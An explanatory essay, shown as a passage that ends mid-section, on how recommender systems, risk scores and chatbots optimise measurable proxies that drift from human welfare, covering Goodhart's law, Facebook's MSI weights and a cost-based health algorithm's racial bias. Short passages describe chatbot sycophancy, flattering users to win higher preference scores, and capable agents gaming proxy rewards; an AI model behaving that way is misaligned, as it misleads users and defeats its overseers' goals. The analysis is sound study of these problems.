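# How Optimised AI Recommendations Can Depart from Human Welfare and Dignity

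## How an AI recommendation is made and what it optimises

An AI recommendation is an output that ranks, scores or advises but leaves the final choice, at least formally, to a person. AI systems now order what people read and watch, inform the decisions officials and doctors make about them, and advise them when they ask a chatbot what to do. Developers train or tune each system to maximise a measurable quantity, called its objective. Much of what is good for a person is hard to measure, so the objective can come to differ from what is good for people, and the difference can persist for a long time if nobody able to correct the system is checking it.

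Some AI recommendations go to the person they concern, and others go to someone who makes decisions about that person. The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) shows a user posts in a particular order, and a chatbot advises a man who asks whether he should leave his job with nothing else lined up. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, when a caller reports worries about a child, the child-welfare worker who must decide whether to investigate the family sees a score between 1 and 20. Hospital doctors see comparable scores for their patients.

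Engineers have called the software behind feeds "recommender systems" since 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian proposed the name in a computing journal. 4TU.Ethics' *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026) traces the idea back to Tapestry, a 1992 system at the Xerox PARC laboratory that let readers record their reactions to documents so that others could filter by them. It also argues that the name has influenced how people see these systems, because they associate recommending with trusted advisers and would have asked harder questions about something called, for example, "preference shapers".

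### The feed

Platforms keep much of their code private, but the general design of their recommenders is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found similar stages across platforms.

The process begins with moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower place later on. This step is usually the same for all users, while the later ones are personalised. Candidate generation then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user. On a feed built around accounts the user follows, the candidates are mostly those accounts' new posts. Elsewhere, a smaller version of the ranking model that needs less computation makes a rough first selection. Ranking then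 scores each candidate separately and sorts them by score. The top ten might therefore all concern the same political row, so a final re-ranking stage spreads similar items across the list before the user sees the top of it.

X published the working code for its recommendations on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026) reviewed it in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for a Russian security news site. X drops posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account. When there are several posts by one author, it multiplies their scores by a factor that shrinks with each further post but never falls below 0.25.

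Most of the interest lies in the ranking number. Platforms build it mainly from engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. Machine-learning models, trained on past behaviour, predict how likely this user is to like, comment on or share this post if it appears. A formula then weights those predictions and adds them up. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on feeds and authenticity, reproduces the simplified version that Thorburn, Bengani and Stray published:

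Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the user looks at the item. The three penalties are estimates of what kind of item it is, regardless of what the user does with it. These penalties are why Thorburn and his co-authors insist that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

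Two invented posts illustrate the arithmetic. One explains how to apply for a heating grant, and the other is an angry and not very accurate attack on the town council. The example measures dwell time in minutes because the formula gives no unit.

| Term | Weight | Grant post: prediction | Grant post: points | Council post: prediction | Council post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
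| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | 1.16 | | 1.38 |

The council post ranks first, even though the user is four times as likely to like the grant post and the penalties lower the council post's score much more. If an engineer lowers the weight on comments from 3 to 1, the grant post's score drops to 1.12 and the council post's to 1.08. The grant post then ranks first, although neither the posts nor the user has changed.

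X's real weights have the same structure. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, while a tap on "not interested" has a weight of −43.2 and a report −234. X's developers added a note on 14 August explaining that each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will take the action, not the number of times people have taken it. Some readers wrongly concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes, and Social Media Today wrongly described some of the weights as points "per action". Reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so a small weight on them would have almost no effect on the score. For a viewer with a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

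### The risk score

Developers build a risk score from past cases with known outcomes. They collect the facts that were on file at the time of each case, and a statistical procedure finds the weights for those facts that best reproduce the outcomes. Staff then apply the same weights to new cases. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the outcome its tool predicts is whether safety problems will be so serious that a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years of the report. An earlier version used more than 100 factors for each child, according to the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), and combined them by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The screener saw only the highest score of any child on the referral.

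Investigation is the default for referrals that the tool flags automatically, but the screener or a supervisor may still decline it, however high the score. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) records that staff followed this default 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. That rate makes blind deference unlikely, which matters because the usual fear about such tools is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. The rate doesn't show whether staff departed from the default in the right cases.

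### The chatbot

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then use human ratings to shape its answers. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, though methods vary and some developers let another AI model do part of the rating. The developers use a large number of these picks to train a second program, the preference model, which gives any answer a number. In the standard version, if one answer's number is higher than another's by d, the predicted chance that a rater would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 50% when the numbers are equal and about 73% when d is 1. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher numbers, which makes predicted approval the objective. If a man asks about his plan to leave his job, nothing in this procedure records whether he was glad a year later that he left, and an answer praising the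 plan as brave may get a higher number than one with questions about his savings. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### Where people choose

All three systems are mathematical, but people decided what they should aim at, beginning with the outcome to measure. Nobody can directly measure whether a post was worth reading or a child is safe, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. Early feeds often used clicks, which favoured catchy headlines over good articles. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Yahoo, Facebook and others then introduced dwell time, and warns that moving from clicks to time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

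Allegheny County made a similar revision. It once also scored the chance that a family would be referred again within two years after staff had dismissed a referral. The department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* methodology report (2019) states that this outcome was less strongly linked to the county's actual concern, serious abuse and neglect. Court-ordered removal is a closer proxy, but it records a judge's decision, and a child can be harmed without a court ever hearing of it. The county's public page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* nevertheless describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which should not be treated as the same thing as the likelihood of removal.

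The next step is to set the weights. YouTube favours watch time, while TikTok favours retention and time in the app. Google and LinkedIn have let an algorithm pick the weights that best raise an overriding metric, so people choose the metric instead of the weights. Screen layout matters too, because more people press a bigger like button, and each like then means less. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre at Columbia University, says companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers. That is probably right as a first approximation, but subscription services depend on keeping their customers, and even platforms funded by advertising often choose the ads with a separate system that has a different objective, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points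 out.

Every objective has a time horizon, whether or not anyone discussed it. Allegheny County's is two years, a feed's may be the next few seconds, and the chatbot's raters judge an answer soon after reading it. Changing the horizon can change which design looks better. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) notes that a less varied feed may keep people more engaged today but wear them out over the long run.

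Finally, someone decides whose interests the system takes into account. A music service has to keep artists as well as listeners. Driving directions that save each driver two minutes can fill a quiet street with traffic, affecting residents who may never have used the app. Developers can make this decision openly. In one project that Stray, Vendrov and their co-authors describe, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a volunteer food delivery service each helped to build a model of their own views, and the models then voted on how to match deliveries. The project's researchers reported that food was distributed better and that participants saw the distribution as fairer.

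### What recommendations are good for

Recommendation meets a real need, because people face far more material than they can look at and some rule has to choose what they see. Showing the newest posts first works well on a small network. Brookings explains that it fails on a large one because the volume of posts grows while users' free time does not, and because anyone who wants an audience has a reason to post constantly. Search cannot fully replace recommendation either, since people cannot search for news they have not heard of.

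AI recommendations can offer more than convenience. Brown discusses a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with that theme. The suggestions led her to consider the question, but she answered it herself. A risk score can also combine records that no screener has time to read during a phone call. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page reports that an independent Stanford evaluation in 2019 found more accurate identification of children who needed help. The centre's researchers designed the tool, so they are not neutral, but they did not carry out the evaluation. A chatbot is also available when friends are asleep, for example to discuss a resignation letter at two in the morning.

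### Welfare, autonomy, dignity and oversight

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, though theories differ on what this consists of. Platforms mostly estimate it from revealed preferences, meaning what they infer a person wants from his or her choices. Brown shows that a choice may reveal little. A user may stop on a video for twelve seconds out of enjoyment, out of irritation, or because a spouse has started talking, and the log looks the same in each case. A stated preference, what a person says he or she wants when asked, can differ from a revealed one. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. A third kind, the reflective preference, is what a person would endorse wanting after informed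 thought.

Autonomy means governing one's own choices by reasons and desires one endorses. Recommendations can affect it by changing what a person wants, which is called a preference shift. They can also be a form of manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's capacity for reflective choice, although definitions differ. Dignity is the equal standing of every person, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means or as a thing to be processed. A family might object on grounds of dignity even to an accurate score.

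These values can conflict within a single recommendation. Stray, Halevy and their co-authors raise the case of a user whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder and who wants to see dieting videos. Suppose research indicates that such videos make people in her condition worse. A platform that shows them to her follows her expressed wish but damages her welfare. A platform that withholds them without telling her may protect her health, but it overrides her decision because of a medical guess she did not ask for. If on reflection she would prefer not to want the videos, withholding them seems much less of an affront to her autonomy. The platform cannot infer that preference from her viewing history, and it has not asked her.

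Oversight of such cases is checking by people or bodies who can detect a fault, understand it and have it corrected. It is weak when they lack the information, power, time or motive to do so. X's release of its code gives outsiders a good deal of information but no power to change a weight. The release is also incomplete. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the company withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict rule-breaking, on the ground that spammers would exploit them. Allegheny County's screeners do have power over individual cases, and some of them told evaluators why they need it. The department's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) reports that screeners who lacked confidence in the score worried that it could not take into account a family's individual circumstances, such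 as already receiving services and doing better.

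## When a measured target replaces the goal

The screeners in Allegheny County worried about facts the score left out. Such an omission does limited harm when the number is only one of several pieces of information. It can do much more harm when a system, or a whole company, works to raise the number.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, traces it to Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people put pressure on them "for control purposes". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) repeats a later, better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, since many targets keep working for years. More recent work tries to establish when targets stop working.

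### Two ways a proxy fails

A proxy can fail because it omits something that matters. The simplified feed formula counts comments but doesn't measure whether readers come away better informed, so it could rank the angry council post above the one on heating grants even if readers would learn more from the second.

A proxy can also fail at extreme values, even if it follows the goal closely over the ordinary range. Suppose a news site uses reading time to measure interest. Among articles that hold people for between one and five minutes, more time probably does mean more interest. But the longest reading time of the day may come from a tab left open over lunch. This matters little to an editor who looks at averages, but a program that searches millions of visits for the highest value will keep finding open tabs. *Embedded Agency* calls this "extremal Goodhart" and warns that weak optimisation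 may not reveal it. In a milder effect, regressional Goodhart, the top scorers on any imperfect measure are partly lucky. A statistician can allow for luck by marking high scores down, but that correction does not help where the relationship between the measure and the goal has changed.

How badly a measure fails at extremes depends on how likely very large errors are, meaning large gaps between the measure and the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) first considers errors that follow a normal distribution, in which very large ones hardly ever occur. The correlation between measure and goal then weakens only slowly as one selects for higher values of the measure. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous ones are rare but not negligible, the correlation can turn negative. The paper calculates that picking the top 1% safely can require a correlation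 of 0.99995 between goal and measure, far higher than clicks or questionnaires provide.

Both the goal and the measurement error can have heavy tails. If extremely good items are more common than extremely mismeasured ones, most top-ranked items are good, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* classes this case as benign. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats correlation between the measure M and the goal G as only a first check. Its definitions follow the average value of G among items whose M exceeds a rising threshold. In the best case that average rises to its maximum, and in the strong form of the law it falls to its minimum.

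### A model of omission

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a model to determine when leaving something out of an objective is enough on its own to do serious damage. In the model, a human designs an objective and a "robot", meaning any AI system, pursues it. The human cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are finite, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot increases the value of its objective step by step until it can increase it no further.

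If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resources to increase something in its objective, and score higher.

An omitted attribute's lowest possible value may be tolerable, so a second theorem sets out when the human ends up badly off. It requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, in a large class of cases where each further unit of an attribute brings less and less welfare for the resources it uses. Optimisation will then eventually push the human's welfare below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result covers every choice of included attributes and every optimisation method,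 so a better-designed proxy doesn't prevent this outcome if it still omits an attribute and nobody ever changes it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of these four quantities cannot sum to more than 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because they are easier to measure. Total welfare is highest, at 20, when all four quantities are 5. The objective is highest when the two measured quantities are about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a total welfare of about 14.1. If optimisation starts from a chronological or random feed, total welfare rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever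 attributes the designer measures, as long as some are missing.

In a smaller, numerical example of the turning point, a feed divides ten units of effort between provocation (x) and information (y). People benefit from both, since a feed without any argument is dull, but each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Welfare is √x + √y. The proxy is √x alone, because reactions to provocation are easy to count.

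| Provocation (x) | Information (y) | Proxy (√x) | Welfare (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The feed starts at x = 2. Up to x = 5, the proxy and welfare rise together, and an honest survey of users would confirm the improvement. Beyond that point, welfare falls while the proxy continues to rise. At x = 8, the proxy has doubled, but welfare is back where it started. Giving up the last unit of information lowers welfare by 0.84, more than three times the total gain from x = 2 to x = 5.

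Early success misleads here because the engineers ran their tests while provocation was scarce, when adding more of it helped. Those tests provided no evidence about what would happen once information was scarce instead, but the good results gave the engineers a reason to trust the proxy and optimise it harder.

Welfare in the example never drops below 3.16, because information cannot fall below zero. The unlimited loss in the theorem requires an omitted attribute that can become very bad, as trust between neighbours can turn into open hostility.

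One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the robot from changing anything that its objective leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the designer must protect many things without having listed them. The protection can also block improvements. With all ten units in use, holding information at 8 prevents the helpful move from x = 2 to x = 5 as well as the harmful one that follows.

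The other remedy is to let the human replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may waste resources, because it could destroy a great deal of information for a tiny gain in provocation before the first check. The only safe policy would then be never to start it. If the robot instead takes from the omitted attributes only what it can use for the included ones, the human can choose as the objective the attributes that currently yield the most welfare for the resources they use. Gains in the proxy will then also be gains in welfare for some distance from the starting point.

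At x = 2 that choice is provocation, because a little more of it adds twice as much welfare as a little more information would. At x = 5 the two would add the same amount, so this is the point to stop or change the objective. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and react. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each would be hard to build.

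### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra appointments and dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so an algorithm helps to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such commercial tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of one such tool, which outsiders can rarely get. They compared its scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

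The programme's goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the tool was built to predict next year's medical costs. It did not use race as an input. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about equal costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year because they received less care. A cost forecast omits care that patients needed but never got, because that care was never billed.

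In the study's best-known result, a simulation replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted, which gives a smaller and more practical estimate of the effect of changing the objective. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. Selecting for illness was less useful for controlling spending, because the group selected that way accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group selected for cost.

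The proxy in this case was wrong for one group of patients from the start, yet it did well on the usual checks. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have passed cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Doctors corrected only a little of the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

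The manufacturer accepted the finding. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while HealthExec gives 84%. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, New York's regulators called on the company Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. The successful experiment doesn't establish that hospitals received a changed product.

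Spending is still a common proxy for need elsewhere. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes the same problem in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of public health insurance for older Americans, where payments to insurers still follow past spending patterns.

Later researchers have also looked for ways to detect the fault sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* found that about a thousand patient records, 3% of those available, were enough to tell which outcome would introduce the least bias. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the case using public synthetic data from the original study and converted the cost-based score into a prediction of illness. They detected no error on average, but when they grouped similar patients together, the score predicted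 too little illness for a third of the yearly patient records and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and within it, predictions still differed in accuracy between Black and White patients.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people than contact with friends and family. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a further motive in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might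 eventually stop using the site.

Facebook had little more than a month to choose the weights. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents, describes how the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. Staff also used earlier experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they received more likes or comments. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a substantial comment or message for 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the person responding and the author merely belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Ten substantial comments from friends were therefore worth 300 likes from friends, whether the comments praised the author or insulted him.

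The fivefold weight on emoji reactions was older than MSI. The Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) dates it to 2017. Its headline drew objections because the weight applied to "love" and the other new reactions as well as to "angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* called the emphasis on anger misleading, and Reason pointed out that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. The correction is fair, since the weights never promoted anger above all else. However, Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

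Like the ten-unit feed, MSI did well at first. An internal note quoted by Metz called it "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including the number of daily users. But that summer, Hagey and Horwitz report, many users told Facebook's surveyors that their feeds had got worse. According to a November memo, posts with more negative comments got more clicks, first at the publisher BuzzFeed and then across other popular sites. By April 2019, a Polish political party's social media team was telling Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change.

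BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has reason to blame an algorithm for it, so neither is a neutral source. A change Facebook made in September 2020 provides better evidence. The company set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were just as active as before. Facebook adjusted other signals in the same round of changes, however, so these results don't isolate the effect of the angry weight.

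The documents also show how the ranking system failed at extreme values. Merrill and Oremus report that a typical post had a ranking score of a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few posts reached a billion. Facebook's systems could halve the score of a post they judged harmful, but a post that started at a billion would still score high enough to reach the top of the feed.

Some employees proposed larger fixes. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, suggested removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already done this for posts on civic and health topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company had introduced MSI to measure what was good for users, but it was now rejecting changes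 meant to help them if those changes lowered MSI.

Facebook disputed reporters' conclusions. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why the company has a team to address it. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", since the ranking had always considered likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch. The company formally replied to the Journal's series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). Clegg denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than good, but he did not discuss the ranking weights.

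Facebook did revise the weights. It cut the weight of an emoji reaction from five times that of a like to four times in 2018 and one and a half times in 2020. Later in 2020 it cut the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to twice that of a like. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The weight for "angry" was still zero that October.

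### When the gap stays small

A proxy can be good enough for its purpose. Each model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained also predicted the other models' target outcomes reasonably well, and a hospital that wanted only to forecast its budget could have used the cost model. The theorem about omitted attributes also depends on competition for resources, so a target for page loading time may do no damage if faster loading takes nothing away from what people read.

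Mild optimisation can help people. In the ten-unit example, stopping anywhere between x = 2 and x = 8 leaves them better off than they were at the start. But developers keep building stronger optimisers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable AI agents often achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. That finding concerns agents rather than feeds, but the reason for it, that a better optimiser gets further along the range, would apply to both.

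Above all, people can revise targets. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's objective to a commercial contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality, so the parties sometimes leave it incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. On this view, objectives normally omit things, and the serious mistake is having no plan to change them. This seems right, and it fits the remedy in which a human keeps replacing the objective. Revising a target also requires somebody to measure the goal separately from the proxy, as the researchers did when they counted chronic conditions. Who should have done this earlier is a question about who oversees the system.

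The drift from the original goal is likely to be large when the measured and omitted things compete for the same attention or money and the omitted thing can get very bad. Uncapped scores make the drift worse because a few enormous errors can determine what ranks at the top. It also gets worse when people learn how the scoring works. Until Facebook changed its formula in 2020, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to game the system and reach a wider audience.

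Speed matters as much as any of these. A new weight can change rankings immediately, but the people responsible may need months to discover the effect and longer to agree on a response. Facebook users were complaining about their feeds by the summer of 2018, but the angry reaction kept a positive weight for another two years.

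## Why what people choose can differ from what is good for them

Facebook's users complained about their feeds in 2018 but went on using them. Defenders of ranking by engagement can treat the use as better evidence than the complaints, because complaining in a survey takes little effort, while using the site can take up a whole evening. This defence has two premises: people choose what they prefer, and they are better off when they get it. If both hold, a system that predicts choices and acts on its predictions serves its users' welfare, and nobody at the company has to decide what is good for them.

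Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe this as the dominant justification in research on recommender systems and call it "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and appeals vaguely to old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. If they are right, this justification does not show that recommenders benefit their users, though a particular recommender may still do so.

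### The two premises

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) lists several reasons from behavioural research to doubt that people always choose what they prefer. People give in to temptation, settle for the first acceptable option when they are overloaded, and stick to habits when something better is available.

Platform data may exaggerate these lapses. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person. That makes them easier to predict, so a model trained for accuracy learns mostly from them. Lerman proposes this as a framework for research and does not measure the size of the effect.

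Choices also depend on how a list presents the options. Lerman recounts the MusicLab experiment, in which people judged songs by unknown artists, listed in order of earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, and the same song's popularity varied widely between groups with identical set-ups. A song's quality, measured in a control condition without the ranking, poorly predicted its popularity. A recommender that treated those downloads as preferences would mostly have identified the songs that happened to be downloaded early.

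Economists assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer so that they don't have to judge how other people should live. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) grants that this restraint protects pluralism, but draws on the economist Amartya Sen and later writers to argue that choices also reflect social institutions, identity, power and people's adaptation to their circumstances. Satisfying a want that a system has induced is not the same as the flourishing that comes with a well-informed commitment that the person can still revise.

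Getting what one prefers can fail to make a person better off, even when nobody has changed what that person wants. Uğurel and Yabe describe someone who follows an influencer's tip to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and leaves wishing he had gone to the café nearby. He got what he preferred when he set out. A defender can answer that only informed preferences count towards welfare, and many philosophers would agree. But the choice that the system recorded revealed his uninformed preference, so defining the relevant preferences more carefully makes clicks weaker evidence of them.

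### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines the first premise with a mathematical model. It models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading users rather than from greed. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, assuming the guest loves crisps, when the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

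In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looks at a stream of items, and two "selves" share control. With probability p, the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. It gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q, the content's span. Each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

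A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of the content. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases together gives two formulas:

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

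Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self can foresee all this. If the expected utility is below zero, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish without otherwise improving it.

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Items not wanted | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
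| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | User stays away | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the session almost triples in length while utility falls by nine tenths. A little beyond p = 0.9, the user abruptly quits. Engineers who watched only session length would have seen it rise steadily and would not have known why the user left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, engagement peaks exactly where utility reaches zero, so a platform that maximises engagement will push the user to the brink of leaving.

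The same platform could also average fourteen items per session by keeping p at 0 and raising q to about 0.93, with content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. The user's utility would then be 28. A platform that measures only session length could not distinguish this user from the one whose utility is 1.

Moreishness is not always bad, since gripping items are often also more fun. Suppose each item's value rises with p, from 3 when p is 0 towards 4 as p approaches 1. Utility then climbs from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55 before falling to zero at about p = 0.94, where the average session is nearly twenty items long. As with the feed that divided its effort between provocation and information, the early results would be encouraging because users really would be better off at first.

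Engagement can also be a poor guide to utility when the user is not acting on impulse. For someone who wants to fix a tap, two short videos worth 11 each give a utility of 20 when W is 1. A rambling series of ten videos worth 2 each gives a utility of only 10, but five times the engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement and maximising utility can favour different content only if the most engaging content is more moreish than the most useful content, or if it takes longer and is worth less per item. Conversely, if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

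These theorems are about a hypothetical user. Kleinberg and colleagues make the important assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. They don't argue for this at length, and a defender of engagement ranking need not accept it.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's (now X's) algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered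 questions about every tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

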